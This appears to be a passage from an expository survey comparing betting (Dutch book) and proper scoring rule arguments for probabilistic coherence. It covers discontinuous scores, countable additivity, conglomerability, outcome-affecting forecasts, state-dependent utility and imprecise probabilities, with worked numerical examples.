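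The penalty must also shrink to zero as a forecast approaches certainty in the truth. Suppose someone gives 0.5 to rain and 0 to no rain, and the penalty on the second forecast is infinite if it stays dry. Rival forecasts can avoid the infinite penalty only by raising the 0. If any increase, however small, adds a penalty of at least 1 when it rains, the rivals do worse in that case than the original forecasts, whose total penalty is only 0.25.

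### A score with a jump

Continuity matters for a different reason. Schervish and colleagues' example amounts to the Brier score plus a penalty of 0.5 for any forecast on the wrong side of one half, where a forecast of exactly one half counts as low. The extra penalty is realistic, since it is what the organiser with the tent loses, in units of 100, when a forecast leads him to hire a tent on a dry day or go without one on a wet day. The combined score is still strictly proper, because an honest forecast minimises the expected value of both parts and no other forecast minimises that of the Brier part.

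| Forecasts for rain and no rain | Penalty if it rains | Penalty if it stays dry |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.7 | 1.15 | 0.95 |
| 0.45 and 0.55 | 1.605 | 0.405 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.55 and 0.65 | 1.125 | 0.925 |

De Finetti's remedy, 0.45 and 0.55, no longer works. If it rains, both forecasts are on the wrong side of one half, and the total penalty is higher than for 0.6 and 0.7. Every coherent pair except 0.5 and 0.5 has both forecasts on the wrong side in one of the two states, where its penalty is more than 1.5. The penalty for 0.5 and 0.5 is 1 if it stays dry, compared with 0.95 for 0.6 and 0.7. So no coherent pair beats 0.6 and 0.7, but the incoherent pair 0.55 and 0.65 does.

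The incoherent forecaster therefore still fails the test, but the forecasts that beat hers may also be incoherent. If she switches to 0.55 and 0.65, then 0.51 and 0.61 will beat those, and she can keep improving in this way without ever reaching a coherent pair. This weakens the advice one can give her, but her position is still worse than a coherent forecaster's, because nothing beats a coherent pair in every state. In a contest to name the largest number, by contrast, every choice can be beaten, so no one is at fault for making a choice that can be.

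A lottery between coherent forecasts can be a better remedy. If she announces 0.5 and 0.5 with probability 0.8, and 0.49 and 0.51 otherwise, her average penalty is about 1.10 if it rains and 0.90 if it stays dry. Both are lower than her original penalties.

In *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules*, Pruss (2021) explains geometrically when a coherent remedy exists. He considers finitely many states and drops the assumption that the total is a sum of separate penalties, as he and Nielsen had already done for continuous scores. He plots the penalties of every coherent set of forecasts, with one axis for each state, then adds all lotteries over these points, which fill in the straight lines between them. For scores that are always finite, Pruss proved that every incoherent forecast has a coherent rival that is sure to beat it exactly when the added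 points fill no open gap along the low-penalty edge. Continuous scores have no such gaps, and neither do some scores with jumps. The tent example has a gap between the points (1, 1) and (1.5, 0.5), and the penalties for 0.6 and 0.7 lie just behind it.

### Announcements and beliefs

For Schervish and colleagues, a forecast is something a person chooses to announce, and a score is a loss in utility. Joyce, in *Accuracy and Coherence*, gives the same kind of mathematics a purely epistemic meaning. His scores measure how far a person's degrees of belief are from the truth, whether or not she announces them. Paying a weather forecaster to say something inaccurate doesn't make her beliefs any better. Joyce argues, without appealing to bets or payments, that her beliefs are irrational if other beliefs would be closer to the truth in every possible state.

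He proved a theorem of his own for a set of events exactly one of which must happen. The score must be finite and continuous, and it must improve when every belief moves closer to the truth. In addition, no other set of beliefs may score at least as well as a coherent set in every state. Under these conditions, for each incoherent set of beliefs, some coherent set scores better in every state. The theorem doesn't require the score to be strictly proper or to be a sum of separate penalties.

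The epistemic reading makes continuity matter more. A person can toss a coin to decide what to announce, but it is unclear what it would mean to hold a lottery over degrees of belief, so the remedy for scores with jumps is hard to apply to beliefs. The choice of score also matters more. Under the Brier score, 0.473 and 0.527 beat 0.6 and 0.7 whatever happens, but under the logarithmic score they do slightly worse if it stays dry. Bronfman objects that there may be no single set of coherent beliefs that beats an incoherent set on every reasonable score, so the incoherent person can't be sure that any particular change would help. Joyce replies that the objection fails if one score is correct in each context, even if nobody knows which. On the decision-theoretic reading, the forecaster's stakes determine her score.

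### Is the argument circular?

Norton (2017), in *Circularity in the Scoring Rule Vindication of Probabilities*, argues that the choice of score already contains the conclusion. Suppose that exactly one of three outcomes must happen, and that the Brier score uses cubes instead of squares. Someone who gives 1/3 to each outcome gets a penalty of 0.370 whatever happens. Someone who gives 0.414 to each gets a penalty of only 0.343, although her forecasts add up to 1.24 and are therefore incoherent. Norton shows that even with an exponent of 1.99 or 2.01, incoherent forecasts can beat coherent ones, although the winning forecasts are then only slightly incoherent. He concludes that closeness to the truth settles very little by itself. The defense of coherence depends on strict propriety, a condition that statisticians designed for people whose beliefs were already probabilities.

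Joyce's best answer is that the cubic score is itself flawed. Someone who knows that the three outcomes have equal chances ought to believe each to degree 1/3, and a measure of accuracy shouldn't rate those beliefs as worse than others in every state, as the cubic score does. The same holds for any other coherent beliefs, since a person could learn that the chances match them. Joyce adds that beliefs undermine themselves if they lead their holder to expect that different beliefs would be more accurate. A strictly proper score prevents this for all coherent beliefs.

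Norton compares this to reserving lifeboat places for first-class passengers and then finding that the boat is full. He asks why scores must make room for coherent beliefs but not for others. He mentions Dempster–Shafer theory, which can represent complete ignorance about several outcomes by giving each a degree of belief of zero. Someone who finds that sensible has no reason to accept a test that only coherent beliefs can pass.

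Norton is right that the argument won't persuade such a person, but it isn't empty. Joyce's premise is that coherent beliefs are sometimes reasonable, and his conclusion is that incoherent beliefs never are. Many people would accept the premise while still undecided about the conclusion, and they need the theorem to get from one to the other. The charge also doesn't affect the 2009 theorem, which establishes only that the same forecasts pass the betting test and the scoring test.

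### Why strictly proper scores?

Levinstein (2017), in *A Pragmatist’s Guide to Epistemic Utility*, raises a related worry. Strict propriety is hard to derive from the idea of accuracy, and it excludes some of the most natural measures of distance, such as straight-line distance, the square root of the summed squared errors. Someone who gives 0.9 to rain and 0.1 to no rain expects her distance from the truth to be about 0.25. By those same probabilities, she would expect a distance of only about 0.14 from giving 1 to rain and 0 to no rain.

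This example also shows that the argument doesn't need strict propriety. Straight-line distance is the square root of the Brier total, and taking square roots never changes which of two totals is smaller. The two scores therefore rank forecasts the same way in every state, so under both, the dominated forecasts are exactly the incoherent ones.

Levinstein's own solution is practical, and uses a theorem that Schervish proved in 1989. A person rarely knows in advance which decisions she will base on a belief. Suppose that each possible decision has a threshold $q$, and that she acts as if the event will occur when her probability is above $q$. Weight the thresholds by how likely and how important the decisions are, and write $\lambda$ for these weights. Her expected losses from acting wrongly are then

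$$s(1,x)=\int_x^1(1-q)\,d\lambda(q),\qquad s(0,x)=\int_0^x q\,d\lambda(q).$$

These losses always form a proper score, which is strictly proper if every range of thresholds has some weight. Equal weights give the Brier score. Extra weight on a single threshold, such as the tent organiser's one half, makes the score jump when the forecast crosses that threshold.

Levinstein's account, however, can't serve as a defence of coherence, because it assumes from the start that the person is coherent, on the ground that she would otherwise be open to a sure loss from bets. Working out the losses separately for each state avoids that assumption. Suppose someone offers the forecaster a ticket that pays 1 if it rains, at a price drawn at random between 0 and 1, and she buys it if the price is below her forecast $x$. Compared with a buyer who knew the weather, she loses $x^2/2$ on average if it stays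 dry, from tickets she shouldn't have bought, and $(1-x)^2/2$ if it rains, from profitable tickets she didn't buy. In each case the loss is half her Brier score, and the calculation doesn't use her probability for rain.

If she receives a separate offer for no rain, acting on 0.6 and 0.7 leaves her with less money on average than acting on 0.45 and 0.55, whatever the weather. This assumes that she adds up her gains and losses and cares about their average over the random prices. The argument is still about bets, but no opponent sets the terms, so she gains nothing by misstating her price.

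## Where do betting and scoring give different verdicts?

For any finite set of forecasts, the same forecasters pass the betting test and the scoring test. The two tests can give different results for infinitely many forecasts taken together, and for forecasts that affect the events they predict. They also differ when the value of money depends on the outcome, and when a forecaster wants to announce a range instead of a number.

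### A lottery over all the whole numbers

Suppose a machine will produce a positive whole number, and a forecaster thinks all numbers are equally likely. She can't give every number the same positive probability, because enough of those probabilities would add up to more than 1. So she gives each number a probability of 0, although she is certain that one of them will come up.

Her probabilities are finitely additive, as coherence requires. *Countable additivity* also requires probabilities to add up for infinite sequences of mutually exclusive events. Hers violate it, since infinitely many zeros add up to 0, not 1. De Finetti didn't require countable additivity, and neither test requires it when applied to only finitely many forecasts at a time.

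De Finetti noticed that she is sure to lose if an opponent may make infinitely many bets. Her price for a ticket on each number is 0, so the opponent can take a ticket on every number for free. Exactly one ticket pays 1, so she loses 1 whatever number comes up. An opponent who takes only finitely many tickets can't be sure of winning anything, because the winning number may not be among them.

The Brier score treats her better. Her forecast for the number that comes up incurs a penalty of 1 and all her other forecasts incur none, so her total is always 1. If a rival announces $q_1, q_2, \dots$ and the number $n$ comes up, the rival's total is

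$$1-2q_n+\sum_i q_i^2.$$

The rival therefore does better only if $q_n$ is more than half the sum of the squares. If that sum is infinite, so is the rival's penalty. If it is finite, the forecasts $q_i$ must shrink towards zero, so only finitely many can exceed half the sum. Either way, no rival does better than her in every state. For example, a rival who forecasts 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on has a total penalty of 0.33 if the number is 1, 0.83 if it is 2 and 1.08 if it is 3, and the total approaches 1.33 for large numbers.

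The opponent's bets leave the forecaster worse off than not betting, which would leave her with exactly 0. As Schervish and colleagues point out in *Dominating Countably Many Forecasts*, a forecaster facing a score has no such alternative. She has to announce a forecast, and no forecast guarantees a penalty of 0.

### Why no rival can win

The paper's first theorem generalizes this example to forecasts of numerical quantities, where an honest forecast is the expected value. If a forecaster is coherent, no rival set of infinitely many forecasts has a lower total penalty in every state, provided that a few conditions hold. The scores must be finite, continuous and strictly proper. The forecaster's expected total penalty and the expected total of her absolute errors must both be finite. The scores for different quantities also may not attach heavy penalties to smaller and smaller differences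 between forecasts.

The Brier score shows why the theorem holds. Let $p_i$ be her forecast for the quantity $X_i$ and $q_i$ the rival's. By switching to the rival's forecast she would save

$$(X_i-p_i)^2-(X_i-q_i)^2 = 2(q_i-p_i)(X_i-p_i)-(q_i-p_i)^2.$$

The first term on the right is the payoff of a bet on $X_i$ at her own price, with a stake of $2(q_i-p_i)$. The last term is a fixed fee. Switching to the rival's forecasts is therefore like making infinitely many bets and paying a fee for each.

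If the fees add up to infinity, the rival's penalty is infinite in every state where hers is finite. If they add up to a finite amount, the stakes must shrink to zero. She expects any finite number of the bets to break even, because they are at her own prices. The remaining bets need a separate argument, because a merely finitely additive expectation of an infinite sum need not equal the sum of the expectations. Their expected payoff can't exceed the largest remaining stake times the expected total of her absolute errors, and this product goes to zero as the stakes shrink. She therefore expects all the bets together to break even and, after the fees, expects to lose by switching, so switching can't lower her penalty in every state.

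In the lottery, the opponent wins for certain by keeping the stake at 1 for every number. A rival forecaster can't do the same, because the fees would be infinite.

The condition on small differences is necessary. Schervish and colleagues construct a sequence of increasingly steep scores and a coherent forecaster whose total penalty is always just over 3. If she halved all her forecasts, her total penalty would always be below 1.5.

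The theorem also excludes the logarithmic score, which reverses the result for the lottery. The lottery forecaster gave probability 0 to whatever number comes up, so her logarithmic penalty is infinite in every state. The total penalty for the rival forecasts 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on is always finite, about 1.2 if the number is 1 and 8.2 if it is 10. She therefore fails the betting and logarithmic tests but passes the Brier test.

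With infinitely many states, it also matters how strictly one defines a failure. Suppose the lottery forecaster must pay a fine of $1/n$ if the number $n$ comes up. For any given number, she is certain that $n$ will be larger, so her expected fine is 0 and she is indifferent between facing the fine and not facing it. Yet the fine leaves her worse off in every state. De Finetti's tests don't count this against her, because they require the alternative to be better by at least some fixed amount in every state (*uniform* dominance). The theorem doesn't need this allowance, since it also rules out rivals whose advantage shrinks towards zero.

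### An event that becomes certain whatever she learns

The two tests agree again for conditional forecasts, as an example from the mathematician Lester Dubins shows. A fair coin decides which of two machines will produce a whole number. Machine A produces the number $n$ with probability $1/2^n$. Machine B is the earlier lottery, which produces each number with probability 0.

Before she hears the number, the forecaster gives "machine A and 7" a probability of 1/256 and "machine B and 7" a probability of 0. If she then hears 7, she will be certain that it came from machine A. The same is true of every other number, so she knows that she will be certain of machine A whatever she hears, even though she now gives it a probability of only 1/2.

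A *partition* is a set of events of which exactly one must happen, such as the possible numbers here. Probabilities are *conglomerable* in a partition if the overall probability of every event lies within the range of its probabilities conditional on the members of the partition. The forecaster's probabilities are not conglomerable, because an event with overall probability 1/2 has probability 1 conditional on each possible number.

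An opponent can exploit this by buying a ticket on machine A from her at 0.5. For every number, he also sells her a ticket on machine A at a price of 1, with the sale called off unless that number comes up. If machine A produced the number, she loses 0.5 on the ticket she sold and breaks even on the one she bought. If machine B produced it, she gains 0.5 on the ticket she sold and loses 1 on the one she bought. She loses 0.5 overall in both cases.

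This time the Brier score condemns her too.

| Forecasts for machine A | Penalty if it was A | Penalty if it was B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 overall, 1 given each number | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| 0.75 overall, 0.75 given each number | 0.125 | 1.125 |

Only the conditional forecast for the number that comes up counts, so she has in effect made two forecasts for the same event, 0.5 and 1. Replacing two such forecasts with their average always lowers the total Brier score by half the square of the difference between them, which here is 0.125.

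Schervish and colleagues prove in general that if conditional forecasts are not conglomerable in an infinite sequence of conditions, an opponent can find bets that guarantee the forecaster a loss of at least some fixed amount, and some rival forecasts score better by at least a fixed amount in every state. The result for scores requires the penalties for different conditions to be of comparable size. If the penalty for the number $n$ is the Brier score multiplied by $1/2^{n+1}$, for example, no rival is better by a fixed amount in every state. Conversely, if the forecaster's overall expectation always equals the expectation of her conditional expectations, she passes both tests. Under mild assumptions, this condition is equivalent to conglomerability. The proof of the long-run calibration theorem needs a related condition when feedback can take infinitely many values.

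### Is this an argument for countable additivity?

Countably additive probabilities are conglomerable in every partition of this kind. In 1984, Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane proved that every probability assignment that is only finitely additive is not conglomerable in at least one of them. So if the tests may combine infinitely many conditional forecasts, only countably additive forecasters can always pass them.

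A defender of finite additivity can object to this use of the tests. The forecaster in Dubins's example considers each of the opponent's bets fair, but that makes the whole package fair only if the expected value of an infinite sum equals the sum of the expected values, which she denies.

She also has a reply to the Brier score. By her own probabilities, each conditional forecast has an expected penalty of 0, because she gives machine B probability 0 of producing any particular number. Her expected total for the overall forecast and any finite number of conditional ones is therefore 0.25, and no other report would lower it. But if all the conditional forecasts count, her expected total is 0.75, and she could reduce it to 0.625 by announcing 0.75 throughout. The total over infinitely many forecasts is therefore not a proper score, as the paper notes, so a bad result is weak evidence against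 her beliefs.

The paper's own conclusion is more limited. It considers scoring an improvement on betting because, under the conditions of its theorems, adding infinitely many scores leaves forecasts dominated only where conglomerability fails. Adding infinitely many bets also leaves them dominated in the simple lottery, which involves no conditional forecasts. This advantage is real but depends on the choice of score, since the lottery forecasts are also dominated under the logarithmic score.

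### Forecasts that change the outcome

Both tests compare options state by state, and so far the forecast has not affected which state occurs. But public forecasts can influence the outcome. If a water company announces a high probability of a shortage, people may use less water and prevent it.

Schervish and colleagues show in a 2011 draft that this matters more for scores than for bets. Suppose the company's forecaster gives 0.6 to a shortage and 0.9 to no shortage. These forecasts are incoherent, and 0.35 and 0.65 score better whether or not a shortage occurs.

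| Forecasts for shortage and no shortage | Penalty if there is a shortage | Penalty if there is none |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.9 | 0.970 | 0.370 |
| 0.35 and 0.65 | 0.845 | 0.245 |

Now suppose that announcing 0.6 would alarm people enough to make a shortage very unlikely, while announcing 0.35 would reassure them enough to make one nearly certain. The forecaster then expects a penalty near 0.370 from the incoherent forecasts and near 0.845 from the coherent ones. She does better to announce the incoherent forecasts, even though they score worse in each state, because they make the state with the lower penalty more likely.

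Other pairs of forecasts may not help her either. Any pair with a lower penalty than 0.6 and 0.9 in both states still has a penalty of more than 0.5 if there is a shortage. If every such pair would cause a shortage, she has no reason to switch to any of them.

Economists call this kind of dependence *moral hazard*. It doesn't affect the argument from a sure loss. If she buys tickets on both events at 0.6 and 0.9, she pays 1.50 and gets back 1, so she loses 0.50 whether or not there is a shortage. Not betting is better however her prices affect the chances. With the scores, a large enough change in the chances can reverse her preference, because the best result for the incoherent forecasts, 0.370, is better than the worst result for their rival, 0.845.

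Unlike the betting argument, the scoring argument for coherence therefore has to assume that announcing a forecast doesn't change the probability of the event. This assumption is reasonable for rain, but much less so for bank failures or epidemics.

### Dollars and euros

The value of the payments can also depend on the event. Suppose that a forecaster gives an event a probability of 1/2, and that a dollar is worth the same to her whether or not it occurs. A euro will be worth $1.25 if the event occurs and $1.50 if it doesn't. Her fair price for a ticket that pays one dollar is half a dollar. For a ticket that pays one euro, her fair price $x$ in euros satisfies

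$$\tfrac12(1.25)(1-x)=\tfrac12(1.50)\,x,$$

so $x$ is 5/11. She offers less because the ticket pays only when euros are worth less. Her price for the opposite event is 6/11 in euros and 1/2 in dollars. Her prices add up to 1 in each currency, so she is coherent in both.

The Brier score leads to the same two numbers. Her best forecast is 1/2 if she pays her penalty in dollars and 5/11 if she pays it in euros.

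Calling 1/2 her real probability assumes that a dollar has the same value to her whether or not the event happens. Someone who gave the event a probability of 5/11, and for whom a euro had the same value either way, would quote the same prices and make the same forecasts, so we can't distinguish the two people by betting or scoring. This general problem is known as *state-dependent utility*. Because of it, neither method measures belief unless we already know how the person values the payments.

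In *Elicitation for sets of probabilities and distributions*, Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues (2025) mention a small difference that remains between the methods. The forecaster doesn't care which currency she uses for fair bets, because their expected value is zero in both, but she does care which she uses to pay a Brier penalty. In this example, she expects to lose $0.25 if she pays in dollars and about $0.34 if she pays in euros. Most of the gap arises because a euro is worth more than a dollar, but a small difference remains after adjusting for that. If the penalty unit in euros is worth one dollar on average, she expects to lose about $0.248, so she slightly prefers to pay in euros.

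### Ranges instead of numbers

A forecaster with little evidence may be unwilling to give a single probability for rain. In betting, she can name two prices instead. She might buy tickets at 0.5 or less and sell them at 0.7 or more, and she avoids a sure loss if at least one probability assignment fits all her ranges. Scores are harder to adapt. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane, in *Forecasting with Imprecise Probabilities*, consider a Brier score that uses her upper number if it rains and her lower number if it stays dry. Anyone can then avoid all penalties by announcing "between 0 and 1" every day, so they compare a forecast only with others that are at least as informative. In 2012 they proved that no continuous real-valued score is strictly proper for lower and upper forecasts. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler, in *Scoring imprecise credences*, use a slightly more general version of this theorem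 against Joyce, who wants to allow imprecise beliefs and also judge beliefs by their accuracy.

Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025), in *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*, trace the impossibility to indecision. If a forecaster's probability for rain is anywhere from 0.5 to 0.7, one report may look better at 0.5 and another at 0.7, and her beliefs don't determine which to prefer. In their solution, the person who will use the forecast may follow one of several rules, such as averaging the probabilities in her range or preparing for the worst of them, and tells her only how likely each rule is. A score that picks the rule at random with those probabilities is strictly proper for ranges, but the impossibility returns if she isn't told them.

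Schervish and colleagues keep the ordinary strictly proper scores and ask instead which single forecasts the forecaster would find acceptable. The answer depends on how she makes decisions. If she accepts every forecast that is best under at least one of her probabilities, the acceptable forecasts are exactly her set of probabilities, even if that set has gaps. If she rejects a forecast only when a single other forecast is better under all her probabilities, the numbers in the gaps are acceptable too. If she chooses the forecast with the best worst-case expected score, she accepts only one, which under the Brier score is the number in her range closest to 1/2. But a single scored forecast reveals only one member of her set, so the examiner has to trust her to list the others.
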